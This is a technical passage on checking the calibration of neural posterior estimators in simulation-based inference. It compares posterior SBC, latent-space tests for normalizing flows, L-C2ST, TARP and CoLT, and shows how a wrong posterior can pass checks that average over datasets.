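Posterior SBC detects the narrow flow, but less easily than prior SBC does. The flow's first posterior is too narrow, so the parameters drawn from it are too close to the centre, and the second posterior contains them more often than it would if the first had the right width. The shortfall in coverage is therefore 3 percentage points, compared with 9 under prior SBC, and detecting it takes about eight times as many rounds.

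The network that always returns the prior passes, because both sets of draws come from the same distribution. A network that always returned any other fixed distribution would pass too. Säilynoja and colleagues also ranked the log-likelihood in their two MCMC studies. Doing so here would expose such a network, because θ′ produced the new data and tends to fit them better than the other draws do. If the likelihood can't be computed, the analyst would need another test quantity that depends on the data.

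The last row is more troublesome. A network that has learned the exact posterior under the wrong prior still updates from one dataset to the next exactly as Bayes' theorem requires, so it passes posterior SBC with every test quantity. This could happen if someone trained the flow on a wider range of parameters than the intended prior and forgot to correct for it. Prior SBC can catch the mistake because it draws parameters from the intended prior. There is therefore good reason to run both tests.

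Even without such a mistake, passing the test is "necessary but not sufficient", according to Säilynoja and colleagues. The test averages over the datasets that the posterior predicts, so it can miss errors that cancel out or a fault in a small part of the posterior. Both are less of a risk than in prior SBC because the posterior covers a much smaller region than the prior.

### Doubling the data

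In posterior SBC, the flow has to handle the observed and simulated data together, which is usually twice as much data as the analyst has. The flows in the decision-making study could do this because they were trained on a range of dataset sizes. With a range of 50 to 150 observations, an analyst can double any dataset of up to 75. A flow that accepts only a single image or a time series of fixed length would need retraining on pairs.

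The extra data also change what the test measures. In the Gaussian example, the augmented posterior has a standard deviation of 0.58, while the posterior the analyst will report has one of 0.71. A flow could be accurate for one measurement and inaccurate for two, or the reverse. Cai and colleagues accept that posterior SBC is valid but say it comes "at the cost of changing the quantity of interest". Running prior SBC at both sizes, as in the decision-making study, guards against a general failure at the larger size but not against one specific to the observed data.

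Säilynoja and colleagues suggest using random subsets of the observed data, so that each subset plus its simulated data is the same size as the original dataset. The analyst must then refit both posteriors in every round, which takes little compute with a flow. What to subset depends on the problem. For example, a clinical study could gain new patients, but an election model cannot gain new states.

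*Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) proposes a more general test, *localized SBC*, in which the analyst chooses a distribution of parameters concentrated around values that suit the observed data. Posterior SBC is the special case in which this distribution is the posterior itself. Choosing the distribution gives the analyst more control over how local the test is, but a poor choice could concentrate the test around the wrong parameter values.

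*Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) presents posterior SBC as the way to validate inference for specific data, and the Python package Simuk now includes it. According to Simuk's guide, *Posterior Simulation-Based Calibration*, the user must supply a model that can accept the enlarged dataset. The guide demonstrates a failure by dropping seven of the eight original observations from the second fit, which makes the ranks clearly depart from uniformity. Its examples use only 50 rounds, which is enough to reveal a fault that large. However, when measured coverage is near 90%, 50 rounds give a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a check with 50 rounds would usually miss the narrow flow in the table.

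## Testing a conditional normalizing flow in its latent space

Most of the checks described so far need only draws from the learned posterior, and a few also need its density. With a conditional normalizing flow, an analyst can also use the inverse of the map θ = T(z; x) from Gaussian noise to parameters. Given a simulated dataset x and the parameter θ that produced it, the analyst can compute z = T⁻¹(θ; x), the noise vector that the flow maps to θ for that dataset. The space of these noise vectors is called the *latent space*.

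The learned posterior q(θ|x) equals the true posterior p(θ|x) if and only if the inverse map sends draws from the true posterior to a standard Gaussian. To prove it, let θ be a draw from p(θ|x):

- If q = p, then θ has the same distribution as T(Z; x) with Z ~ N(0, I), so T⁻¹(θ; x) ~ N(0, I).
- If T⁻¹(θ; x) ~ N(0, I), then θ = T(T⁻¹(θ; x); x) is a Gaussian vector passed through T, so its distribution is q, and p = q.

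In the Gaussian example, the narrow flow is T(z; x) = x/2 + 0.57z, and its inverse is z = (θ − x/2)/0.57. Draws from the true posterior have mean x/2 and standard deviation 0.71, so the inverse maps them to a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.25 instead of 1, for every x.

The error, measured by KL divergence, is the same in latent space because the change of variables is invertible (Coeurdoux, Dobigeon and Chainais, 2023, *Normalizing flow sampling with Langevin dynamics in the latent space*). For the narrow flow it is 0.058 in either space. The advantage of working in latent space is that one of the two distributions is known exactly and is the same for every dataset.

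A simulation still gives only one true draw per dataset, so a test has to combine datasets. The simplest way is to pool all the latent vectors, but then errors can cancel. For example, the network that always returns the prior has the map T(z; x) = z. At x = 3, this map sends the true posterior to a Gaussian centred at 1.5, yet the latent values pooled over all datasets follow N(0, 1) exactly.

### The coordinate test

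Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2022), in *Validation Diagnostics for SBI algorithms based on Normalizing Flows*, a workshop paper, turned the theorem into a test. They pass each latent coordinate through the standard normal distribution function Φ, which gives

Pᵢ = Φ(zᵢ), where zᵢ is the i-th coordinate of T⁻¹(θ; x).

The learned posterior is correct at x if and only if, given x, the Pᵢ are independent and each is uniform between 0 and 1. The global test checks uniformity over all simulated pairs. The local test estimates the distribution of each Pᵢ at the observed dataset, using the regressions of Zhao and colleagues. Because there is one test per coordinate, Linhart and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction.

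With a single parameter and an increasing map, P is simply the share of the learned posterior below the true value, so the global version is SBC with an unlimited number of posterior draws. With several parameters the two tests differ, because a latent coordinate usually depends on more than one parameter. Suppose the true posterior is Gaussian with unit variances and a correlation of 0.9, and a flow has learned the right variances but a correlation of only 0.5:

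θ₁ = z₁, θ₂ = 0.5z₁ + 0.87z₂.

SBC on each parameter separately would miss this error. But for true draws, the inverse map gives z₂ = (θ₂ − 0.5θ₁)/0.87, which has a standard deviation of 0.68 instead of 1, so a histogram of P₂ would have a clear hump in the middle.

Checking each latent coordinate separately does not always reveal such an error. If the flow had learned no correlation, its map would be θ₁ = z₁, θ₂ = z₂. Each coordinate would then be exactly normal, and only their correlation of 0.9 would reveal the error. The test must therefore also check that the coordinates are independent.

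### Why zero correlation is not enough

Zero correlation implies independence when the coordinates are *jointly* normal, but coordinates that are each normal need not be jointly normal. Linhart and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that once every coordinate is normal, independence amounts to a covariance matrix equal to the identity.

In one counterexample, z₁ is drawn from a standard Gaussian and a fair coin toss determines z₂, which equals z₁ on heads and −z₁ on tails. By symmetry, z₂ is also standard normal, and the covariance is ½E[z₁²] − ½E[z₁²] = 0. But the two coordinates always have the same absolute value, so every point lies on one of two diagonal lines.

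A smoother version could occur in practice. Suppose the true posterior is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with unit variances, one with correlation 0.9 and the other with −0.9, so that its draws form an X. A flow that returned two independent standard Gaussians would pass, because its latent coordinates would each be normal and have zero correlation. But its 50% HPD regions would contain the true parameters 59% of the time. The squares of the coordinates would also reveal the error, since their correlation is 0.81.

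The workshop paper did not include a practical test of independence and left that to future work. A valid test has to examine the coordinates jointly.

Dheur and Ben Taieb (2025), in *Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows*, use the length of the latent vector, a single number that depends on all coordinates. For a correct flow with d parameters, this length follows a chi distribution with d degrees of freedom. Small errors in individual parameters add up in the length. If ten independent parameters all have the narrow flow's error, the ball that should hold 90% of the latent vectors holds only 58%. The length would also reveal the error in the X-shaped posterior. But it does not measure direction, so if the true draws filled only the half of latent space where z₁ is positive, their lengths would still have the right distribution.

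Dheur and Ben Taieb also use the lengths to correct the flow. They estimate the distribution of lengths on held-out data and stretch or shrink the Gaussian noise so that its lengths match. For the narrow flow, the correction multiplies z by 1.25, which recovers the exact posterior. Unlike the conformal corrections, which adjust only the regions, this one produces a new posterior with a density. Across 29 tabular regression datasets and one image regression dataset, it improved the calibration of the lengths and the log loss. Because it applies the same stretch whatever the data, it cannot repair a flow that is too narrow on some data and too wide on others.

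### The brain-signal experiment

Linhart and colleagues tried the coordinate test on the Jansen–Rit model, which simulates brain signals as time series of 1,024 points. The model has four parameters. Two determine the signal's amplitude, and a third, the gain, rescales the whole signal, so different combinations of parameter values can produce similar data. The flow had ten autoregressive layers, in which each coordinate's transformation depends on the coordinates before it. Linhart and colleagues trained the flow on 50,000 simulations and kept another 10,000 for the tests.

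SBC detected no problem with any of the four parameters, but in the latent test all four coordinates deviated from uniformity beyond the 95% limits. An error in how the flow models the dependence between parameters, as in the correlation example, would explain the different results. The trade-off between gain and amplitude makes such an error plausible, but the paper does not establish that it is the cause. In a ten-layer flow, a failed latent coordinate also can't be attributed to any particular parameter.

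Two facts limit the conclusions one can draw about the tests' merits. With 10,000 simulations, the standard error of an empirical distribution function is at most half a percentage point, so the tests would reject even a flow with a small error. When the same researchers returned to this model in *L-C2ST*, with the same sizes of flow and datasets, a global test of HPD coverage also found the flow inconsistent. An analyst could therefore have found the problem without testing in latent space, though not by running SBC on each parameter separately.

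The local test used signals simulated with the gain varying across its prior range, from −20 to 20, and the other three parameters fixed. The flow did well near a gain of 0, but two of the four coordinates became increasingly biased towards the ends of the range, in opposite directions at the two ends. With four coordinates and 100 levels each, the test took 400 regressions, not counting any repetitions to find the p-values, and the estimates were still noisy. The test did not cover independence, which was unnecessary because uniformity had already failed.

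### A classifier that needs no true posterior draws

The local classifier two-sample test (L-C2ST) checks the whole posterior at a given dataset with one classifier instead of hundreds of regressions. It uses simulated pairs of parameters and data, so it doesn't need the true posterior draws that an ordinary C2ST requires.

For each held-out pair (θₙ, xₙ), the analyst puts the pair itself in class 1. Class 0 gets the same dataset with a parameter drawn from the learned posterior, (θ′ₙ, xₙ). Since both classes contain exactly the same datasets, the data alone carry no information about the class. The classifier can do better than chance only by judging whether a parameter suits its dataset better under p or under q. The best possible classifier gives class 1 the probability

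d(θ, x) = p(θ|x) p(x) / [p(θ|x) p(x) + q(θ|x) p(x)] = p(θ|x) / [p(θ|x) + q(θ|x)].

The factor p(x) cancels, so for any fixed dataset this is the same classifier that a C2ST with true posterior draws would learn. If q = p, it returns ½ everywhere.

At the observed dataset x₀, the test statistic is the average of (d(θ, x₀) − ½)² over draws from the learned posterior, so this stage again needs no draws from the true posterior. With the best classifier, the statistic is zero if and only if the learned posterior is correct at x₀. Classification accuracy would not work as the statistic, because the analyst could measure it only on the learned draws. If the learned posterior is a Gaussian twice as wide as the true one, the best classifier recognises almost exactly half of the learned draws, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

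The statistic can be small even when the error matters. For the narrow flow it is 0.0037, meaning the probabilities typically differ from ½ by 0.06. Probabilities from a classifier trained on limited data also differ from ½ by chance, so the analyst needs a null distribution. L-C2ST builds one by repeatedly shuffling the class labels, retraining the classifier and recomputing the statistic. It then computes the p-value as in the local coverage test.

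The flow version, L-C2ST-NF, moves the whole procedure to latent space:

1. For each held-out pair, compute z = T⁻¹(θₙ; xₙ) and put (z, xₙ) in class 1.
2. Draw a new vector from N(0, I) and put it in class 0 with the same xₙ.
3. Train the classifier on the two classes.
4. Draw new vectors from N(0, I), evaluate the classifier on them at x₀, and average (d(z, x₀) − ½)².
5. For the null distribution, repeat steps 2 to 4 with Gaussian vectors in both classes.

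Step 5 does not involve the flow. Under the null hypothesis, the latent vectors are standard Gaussian for any flow and any dataset, so the analyst can train the null classifiers once and reuse them for every observed dataset and for a retrained or different flow on the same problem. In plain L-C2ST, the analyst can also reuse the null classifiers for any observed dataset, but has to train new ones for a new flow because the training data include draws from the flow.

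When the test rejects the learned posterior, the classifier can also show where the posterior is wrong. Deistler and colleagues recommend plotting the classifier's probabilities over the posterior. Values below ½ mark regions where the learned posterior has too much probability, and values above ½ mark regions where it has too little. In the brain-signal model with a gain of 10, such a plot indicated that the flow's posterior was too wide for every pair of parameters.

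### Power and cost

*L-C2ST* compares both versions with a C2ST that uses draws from the true posterior and with a local version of the HPD test. It uses six benchmark problems and 50 test runs per setting. All the tests rejected correct posteriors about 5% of the time, as intended.

On Two Moons, with a flow trained on 1,000 simulations, L-C2ST-NF reached full power with 2,000 held-out simulations. The local HPD test needed 5,000. Surprisingly, so did the C2ST, even though it used true draws and L-C2ST-NF did not. One likely reason is that the C2ST classifier worked in parameter space, where it had to learn the shape of two crescents before it could detect small departures from them.

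L-C2ST-NF, the flow version, did better than plain L-C2ST on most problems with complicated posteriors, but plain L-C2ST was as good or better on the two problems with Gaussian posteriors. When the researchers replaced ten summary statistics with 100 raw data values in a regression problem with ten parameters, plain L-C2ST and the local HPD test lost much of their power, but L-C2ST-NF did not.

The table gives the time in seconds to compute one test statistic for SLCP, with a flow trained on 1,000 simulations.

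| Test | 5,000 held-out simulations | 10,000 held-out simulations |
|---|---|---|
| C2ST with true posterior draws | 4.5 | 18 |
| L-C2ST | 5.1 | 34 |
| L-C2ST-NF | 6.8 | 25 |
| Local HPD test | 283 | 938 |

Computing a p-value requires training one more classifier for each null repetition. At about 7 seconds each, 100 repetitions add about 11 minutes, but the flow version needs this training only once per problem.

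The results are less encouraging for flows that are already fairly good. On SLCP, the C2ST with true draws rejected the flow at least 90% of the time at every training budget, so the flow was still wrong even at the largest. Yet the local tests, whose classifiers are trained on joint samples, rejected it less often as the budget grew. The researchers also compared the local statistics with those from true draws on 100 datasets per problem. For flows trained on 100,000 simulations, the L-C2ST-NF statistic correlated significantly with the true-draw statistic on only two of the six problems. On the other four, a low L-C2ST-NF statistic at one dataset was no evidence that the flow did better there than elsewhere.

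In *Panchromatic characterization of the Y0 brown dwarf*, Vasist, Mollière and colleagues (2025) used a flow to infer 26 properties from the infrared spectrum of a brown dwarf, an object with a mass between those of a planet and a star. They trained the flow on about 3.7 million simulated spectra and found good average coverage. They then applied L-C2ST-NF to the real spectrum and two simulated ones. The test did not reject the learned posterior for any of the three, and they concluded that the learned posteriors were close to the true ones.

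That conclusion is too strong. The benchmark problems had at most ten parameters, so they give little idea of the test's power with 26 parameters and more than 1,700 spectral values. Vasist and colleagues also trained the classifier on 50,000 samples from the flow's own training set. Training the flow pushes the latent vectors of these samples towards a standard Gaussian, so the test could miss overfitting. Adding new noise to the spectra during training reduces this risk. Delaunoy warns that such tests cannot guarantee a valid approximation and that their p-values do not measure its distance from the true posterior.

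An analyst can measure the test's power by adding an error of known size. For example, multiplying the latent vectors in class 1 by 1.25 imitates a flow with 0.8 times the correct spread. If the test does not detect this error, its failure to reject the original flow is little evidence that the flow is correct. *L-C2ST* also recommends cross-validating the classifier and checking that its probabilities are calibrated, because the statistic uses those probabilities directly.

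### Errors typical of flows

Flows tend to leave bridges between separate peaks, and these bridges also show up in latent space. When Coeurdoux and colleagues mapped true draws from a two-crescent distribution back to latent space, the draws filled two regions with a nearly empty gap between them. Noise that falls in this gap becomes a parameter value between the crescents, which creates the bridge. They also proved that a flow can approach a distribution made of separate pieces only if the largest stretch in its map grows without limit. An analyst can therefore look for unusually strong stretching as a warning sign, even without true draws.

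The training loss does little to remove bridges. A flow that puts 2% of its probability into a bridge and is otherwise right has a KL divergence of only −log 0.98 ≈ 0.02. In *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows*, Baruah (2025) fitted flows to a two-dimensional posterior with three peaks by minimising the same divergence. A flow that started from a single Gaussian left visible bridges, while one that started from a mixture of three Gaussians separated the peaks almost completely. Their final losses were nearly identical, but the average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.135 with the single Gaussian to 0.079 with the mixture, about the level expected from sampling noise. A mixture of two Gaussians gave 0.237, worse than the single Gaussian, so a more complicated base distribution does not always help.

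A 2% bridge, like a missing peak of the same size, is hard for a classifier to detect. Separate SBC ranks may show a small dip between the peaks. HPD coverage is more useful if the analyst looks at the highest levels. True parameters never fall in the bridge, and because its density is usually low, it lies outside all but the largest HPD regions. With 1,000 test datasets, about 20 true parameters should fall outside the 98% regions, but almost none would if the flow had a 2% bridge at every dataset.

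The latent theorem still holds for a flow whose base is a mixture, provided the mixture replaces the Gaussian in the theorem. The only change to L-C2ST-NF is then to draw the noise from the mixture. The coordinate test cannot be used unchanged, because the coordinates of a mixture are generally neither normal nor independent.

**Probability outside the prior's bounds.** A Gaussian has no edges, so a flow blurs any sharp edge in the posterior. Chen and colleagues tested this with their witch's hat problem, whose prior is uniform between 0.1 and 0.9 for each parameter. They deliberately gave the networks no information about these bounds. The flow put noticeable probability outside them, and this leakage grew substantially worse with more parameters. A diffusion model reproduced the edges much better.

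Leakage outside the prior's bounds is the easiest error to detect, because the analyst knows the prior. The share of draws outside the bounds measures it directly for any dataset, without simulations or draws from the true posterior. Discarding those draws repairs the leak, but the latent tests still apply to the original flow, so they may reject a posterior that is correct once the draws are discarded. Plain L-C2ST avoids this problem if class 0 contains only the draws the analyst kept. Transforming the parameters to an unbounded scale before training prevents the leak.

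If the data determine a combination of parameters very precisely, the posterior lies along a thin ridge, which a flow may make too thick. Chen, Bansal and Scott (2025) imitated this error in *CoLT* by adding a little Gaussian noise to correct draws from a posterior on thin, tree-shaped curves. At a noise level of 0.04, a classifier trained on joint samples rejected the blurred posterior only 6.5% of the time, compared with the 5% expected by chance. SBC and TARP did somewhat better, but still poorly.

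The paper's own test, CoLT, rejected the approximation every time, and still did so 88% of the time at a noise level of 0.015. CoLT resembles TARP, but instead of choosing the reference point at random, it trains one network to choose the point for each dataset and another to define the distance. Both are trained to make the ranks as far from uniform as possible. If the ranks are uniform for every possible choice of point, the approximate and true posteriors are equal. In practice, training covers only some of the choices, so a pass still depends on how well the networks were trained.

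The latent tests could not be used in this example because there was no flow to invert, but they have an advantage in detecting this kind of error. Suppose the true ridge is 0.01 wide and a flow makes it 0.03 wide. On a parameter scale of about 1, a classifier can easily overlook the difference. If one latent coordinate describes the position across the ridge, however, the true draws have a standard deviation of 0.33 in that coordinate instead of 1, and a few dozen simulations would be enough to detect the error.

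Flows can also fail outright when the unknown has many dimensions, as an image does. *High-Dimensional Simulation-Based Inference in Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a problem on which a flow's posteriors were far too narrow and a classifier could tell them from the reference almost perfectly. An error that large can be detected without a special test. The flow performed as well as flow matching and diffusion when the unknown was first compressed with an autoencoder and the flow was trained on the compressed version.

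### Diffusion and flow-matching models

Tests that use only draws work with any generative model. These include SBC, TARP, CoLT, local coverage regressions for single parameters, and plain L-C2ST. For example, *Tokenised Flow Matching for Hierarchical Simulation Based Inference* (2026) applies plain L-C2ST unchanged to a flow-matching posterior, using an ensemble of ten small classifiers. HPD coverage is less convenient because it needs a density.

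The latent tests require the inverse of the map from noise to parameters. Flow matching computes this map by solving a differential equation, as do diffusion models whose samplers add no noise after the initial draw. Solving the equation backwards gives the inverse, so the theorem applies to these models too. But each inversion takes many network evaluations, while a flow with coupling layers needs only one pass, and numerical errors in the solution can be mistaken for errors in the posterior. A diffusion sampler that adds new noise at every step has no inverse, so only the tests based on draws can be used.

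Classifier tests can also lose power on the large problems for which researchers often choose these models. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a tutorial review, reports a high-dimensional experiment in which C2ST did not reliably separate better approximations from worse ones, especially when the posterior differed little from the prior.

Flow-matching and consistency models have a source of error that ordinary flows lack, the number of steps the sampler takes. *Conditional Mean Flows* (2026) measured calibration on Two Moons with a TARP score that is 0 for a calibrated posterior. An ordinary flow scored −0.008. The same trained flow-matching network scored −0.176 with one sampling step and −0.004 with 32. A consistency model, which is designed to need very few steps, scored 0.102 with one step, 0.113 with two and 0.001 with 32. A test result therefore applies only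 to the network with the sampler settings used in the test. An analyst who tests with 32 steps but uses fewer on the real data has not tested the posterior they report.

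## Can a wrong posterior pass tests averaged over datasets?

As Deistler and colleagues warn, errors can average out in rank and coverage tests, and a network that always returns the prior passes these tests. How much this matters depends on whether training is likely to produce such errors and whether a better test can find them.

### Wrong posteriors that pass

Suppose a network returns the prior for every dataset, so q(θ|x) = p(θ) for every x. In SBC, the tester draws the true parameter θ* from the prior, simulates a dataset from it, and then draws M values from q. Those M values don't depend on the dataset, so they and θ* are M + 1 independent draws from the prior, and the rank of θ* is uniform. The same is true for the rank of any test quantity computed from the parameters alone.

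HPD coverage fails to detect the problem for a similar reason. The network's HPD region at level 1 − α is the same set H for every dataset. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, write out its expected coverage:

E[1(θ* ∈ H)] = ∫ p(θ) 1(θ ∈ H) dθ = ∫_H p(θ) dθ = 1 − α.

The average on the left is over parameters and data, but the data drop out because H does not depend on them.

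Training could easily produce a milder version of this error. Suppose that in the Gaussian example a network has learned only half of the true slope, so its posterior has mean x/4 instead of x/2. The NPE loss then pushes the variance towards 0.625, the mean squared error of x/4 as an estimate of θ. The error θ* − x/4 is Gaussian with mean 0 and the same variance, so with that variance the network's ranks are exactly uniform and every HPD region has exactly the right expected coverage. But the network's 90% interval contains 93% of the true posterior probability at x = 0 and only 78% at x = 3.

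Errors of opposite sign can also cancel. Let F be the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the true posterior at x, and let the learned posterior have the CDF

√F when x > 0, and 1 − √(1 − F) when x < 0.

To find the distribution of the ranks, let u be the value of F at the true parameter. Given x, u is uniform between 0 and 1. Let v be the share of the learned posterior below the true parameter. When x > 0, v = √u, so

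P(v ≤ t) = P(u ≤ t²) = t².

When x < 0, v = 1 − √(1 − u), so

P(v ≤ t) = 1 − (1 − t)² = 2t − t².

Positive and negative x are equally likely, and the average of t² and 2t − t² is t, so the ranks are exactly uniform over all datasets.

Central intervals do not reveal the error even at a single dataset. The central interval at level c contains the true parameter when v is between (1 − c)/2 and (1 + c)/2. For x > 0, the probability of this is

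((1 + c)/2)² − ((1 − c)/2)² = c,

and for x < 0 it is also c. Yet setting t = ½ shows that the true parameter lies below the learned median only 25% of the time when x > 0, and 75% of the time when x < 0.

In the Gaussian example at x = 3, this learned posterior's 90% interval runs from −0.48 to 2.42, while the exact interval runs from 0.34 to 2.66. The true parameter lies above the learned interval 9.75% of the time and below it 0.25% of the time. A scientist who used the upper end as a 95% upper limit would be wrong almost twice as often as intended. Its average KL divergence is 0.193, more than three times that of the narrow flow, which fails a coverage test.

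The 90% HPD regions have 91% coverage, and the 50% regions have 52%. With 1,000 simulated datasets, each difference from the nominal level is about one standard error. The local coverage test of Zhao and colleagues could find the error because it checks the whole distribution of v at a given dataset, not just central intervals.

### Test quantities that depend on the data

Lueckmann and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and others treated SBC's failure to detect an approximation that just returns the prior as a limitation of SBC itself. Modrák and colleagues attribute it instead to the choice of test quantities, which had nearly always been single parameters. The proof that ranks are uniform under the exact posterior also holds for a quantity f(θ, x) that depends on the data, and such a quantity can prevent errors from cancelling across datasets.

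Ranking θ when x > 0 and −θ when x < 0 would reveal the error in the cancelling posterior. The true value of the ranked quantity would then fall below its learned median 25% of the time in both cases. In 50 simulated datasets, this would happen about 12 times, more than three standard errors below the 25 expected from a correct posterior. Splitting the datasets by the sign of x and testing each half separately would also reveal the error, but each test would have only half as many datasets. Modrák and colleagues find splitting impractical in general, except when the analyst cares about only one kind of dataset.

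They also prove that one test quantity detects every possible error. It is the ratio of the two densities,

r(θ, x) = p(θ|x) / q(θ|x).

A learned posterior passes SBC with this quantity if and only if it equals the true posterior, apart from differences that have probability zero.

The reason is that errors in the ranks of r all have the same sign. For any dataset and any threshold s of at least 1, the region where r > s has at least as much probability under p as under q. If s is below 1, the same holds because the region where r ≤ s has no more probability under p than under q. The true parameter therefore tends to have a higher ratio than the learned draws wherever q is wrong, so errors on different datasets cannot cancel in the average.

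Computing r requires the true posterior, so it can't be used directly. Modrák and colleagues recommend using the likelihood p(x|θ) of the whole dataset instead. For a network that returns the prior, the likelihood works just as well, because the ratio is then p(θ|x)/p(θ) = p(x|θ)/p(x), which puts the draws for a fixed dataset in the same order as the likelihood. In the Gaussian example, the true parameter has a higher likelihood than a draw from the prior 70% of the time, instead of the 50% expected from a correct posterior.

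Their case studies show how many simulations this takes. The model has two unknown means with a prior correlation of 0.8, and most of the studies use three observations.

- When the program returned the prior, the parameters passed, but the likelihood showed large discrepancies after "just a handful of simulations".
- When the program ignored one of the three observations, it took about 20 simulations to find the error reliably. The likelihood of the ignored observation alone was more sensitive than the joint likelihood. The likelihood of an observation that the program did use passed.
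- When the program ignored one of 20 observations, the joint likelihood showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations. The likelihood of the ignored observation still revealed the error relatively quickly.
- When the program had the right distribution for each mean but no correlation between them, the means passed. The joint likelihood was the first quantity to show a serious problem, and the sum, difference and product of the means also failed relatively quickly.

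The correlation error is quick to detect because it is large. The learned posterior for the difference between the means is 2.2 times too wide, so its central 50% interval contains the truth 87% of the time. In twenty simulations, the interval would contain the truth about 17 times instead of the expected 10.

Another of their theorems explains the result for the observation that the program did use. A posterior that is correct given only part of the data passes SBC with every test quantity that uses no data outside that part. Returning the prior is the special case in which the posterior uses none of the data. A summary network that loses information creates the same problem, and only a test quantity that includes the lost information can reveal it.

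The likelihood is slow to reveal some errors. Modrák and colleagues also tested a program that sampled ordered proportions but had an error in a Jacobian determinant. One of the proportions and the prior density revealed the error fastest, while the likelihood was slow because the error affected the prior.

### Without a likelihood

The likelihood is the best general-purpose test quantity, but it is unavailable for most simulators that require NPE. The flow's own density, q(θ|x), is available, but ranking by it is the HPD test. A flow that returns the prior passes this test because its density does not depend on the data.

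Other quantities computed from the flow's output have the same weakness. If the flow returns the same posterior for two datasets, a quantity that depends on the data only through that posterior cannot distinguish them. The test quantity should therefore also depend on the data directly.

The product θx can be enough. In the Gaussian example, it is larger for the true parameter than for a prior draw 67% of the time, which is nearly as far from 50% as the rate for the likelihood. When the data are more complicated, a summary statistic or an estimate from a separately trained regression can replace x.

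The output of the L-C2ST classifier can also serve as the test quantity. Its ideal value, p/(p + q), rises with the density ratio p/q, so both give the same ranks. This makes SBC sensitive to any error the classifier has learned to recognise. The classifier needs its own simulations, separate from those in the rank test.

### TARP: distance from a reference point

TARP, short for Tests of Accuracy with Random Points, uses a distance as its test quantity. Lemos and colleagues designed it for generative models that produce draws but no density. It has four steps:

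1. Simulate a true parameter θ* and a dataset x, and choose a reference point θᵣ in parameter space.
2. Draw M values from the learned posterior at x.
3. Compute the share of draws that are closer to θᵣ than θ* is.
4. Repeat for many datasets and compare the shares with a uniform distribution.

The test regions are balls around θᵣ, so one set of ranks tests all parameters together. Because the result depends on the parameters' units, Lemos and colleagues scale each parameter to between 0 and 1. If the learned posterior is too narrow, the true parameter is often closer to θᵣ than almost all the draws, or farther away than almost all of them, so the ranks, expressed as shares of the draws, cluster near 0 and 1.

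Their theorem concerns reference points that vary with the data. Suppose that both posteriors have continuous densities and that q is positive wherever p is. If the balls have the right expected coverage at every level and for every function θᵣ(x), then q = p.

The reason, informally, is that if q is wrong, p exceeds q somewhere for some datasets. For each of those datasets, we place the reference point where p is larger, so small balls around these points contain the true parameter more often than q predicts. These errors all have the same sign, so they cannot cancel when we average over datasets.

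TARP can't detect a network that returns the prior if the reference points don't depend on the data. In that case, θ* and the draws are independent values from the same distribution, so ranking them by distance from θᵣ gives uniform ranks. Lemos and colleagues confirmed this with 500 simulations of a Gaussian model, where neither HPD coverage nor TARP with random reference points detected the error. TARP did detect it when they set θᵣ to the first observation plus a random number between 0 and 1.

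The table gives exact or numerically computed results for the Gaussian example. It compares a fixed reference point at 0 with a reference point at the measurement x.

| Learned posterior | Truth closer to 0 than a draw is | Truth closer to x than a draw is |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 50% | 50% |
| Always the prior | 50% | 70% |
| Half-trained, N(x/4, 0.625) | 45% | 61% |
| Cancelling errors | 49% | 65% |

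With 100 datasets and many draws for each, these percentages have a standard error of about 3 points, so placing the reference point at x would reveal all three errors. In this model, ranking the draws by distance from x reverses their ranking by likelihood. The test is therefore equivalent to SBC with the likelihood, but TARP doesn't require computing the likelihood.

The reference point may depend on x in any way, but not directly on θ*, because then even the exact posterior could fail the test.

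TARP can still detect some errors that HPD coverage misses when its reference points don't depend on the data. Lemos and colleagues built a posterior whose bias depended on the true parameter in a way that made HPD coverage look perfect. TARP revealed the bias with every distribution of reference points they tried and with two distance measures. They also applied TARP to an image with 256 unknown pixels, where HPD coverage was intractable. With 500 simulations, it distinguished an exact sampler from a slightly biased one.

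They conclude that passing the test proves that inference is accurate. The theorem supports this only when the test covers all functions θᵣ(x), but a run uses just one distribution of reference points. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a correct posterior, as Dax and colleagues say of almost all existing validation methods.

### CoLT: learning the reference points

CoLT, the test that Chen and colleagues developed, learns its reference points, and optionally its distance, by training networks to make the ranks as uneven as possible. Moving a point slightly usually leaves every rank unchanged, so the ranks provide no useful gradient and the method uses an approximate one. It measures unevenness with a smoothed Wasserstein distance. After training, it computes the ranks on new simulations and applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Because these simulations were not used in training,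 a correct posterior should fail no more often than the chosen error rate.

Chen and colleagues prove that the largest deviation from uniformity, over all reference points and allowed distances, is a distance between p and q. It equals the largest average difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the balls defined by these points and distances. Trained networks may fail to find the worst ball, so apart from sampling noise, the measured value is a lower bound on this distance.

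One of their experiments used a network that returns the prior. Each test had 100 simulated pairs and 500 draws from the network per pair. The table shows how often each test detected the error, averaged over three random seeds, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Test | 3 parameters, 3 data values | 10 parameters, 10 data values | 10 parameters, 50 data values | 100 parameters, 100 data values |
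|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLT, ordinary distance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CoLT, learned distance | 98% | 78% | 69% | 45% |
| C2ST on joint samples | 100% | 100% | 85% | 12% |
| SBC on each parameter | 5% | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| TARP, random points | 5% | 5% | 4% | 7% |

SBC and TARP flagged the wrong posterior no more often than they would flag a correct one, as the proofs above predict. The comparison is unfair to them because SBC used no test quantity that depended on the data, and TARP used no reference points that did. Adding either might have made the error easy to find.

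The version with a learned distance was unreliable. Its average detection rate of 69% has a standard error of 31 percentage points, as would happen if two seeds always led to detection and the third almost never did. Yet on posteriors concentrated along curved surfaces, it did clearly better than the version with an ordinary distance, including when the error was in the tails or in the spread along one direction. It also detected the blurred tree-shaped posterior that the other tests had missed. An analyst who doesn't know what kind of error to expect has reason to run both versions, with a correction for making two tests.

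### Kernel calibration tests

Another family of tests groups datasets by the posterior the network returns. In *Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests*, Glaser, Widmann and colleagues (2025) require that, among all datasets with the same learned posterior, the true parameters follow that posterior. They prove that if a model meets this condition, its HPD regions are never too small on average.

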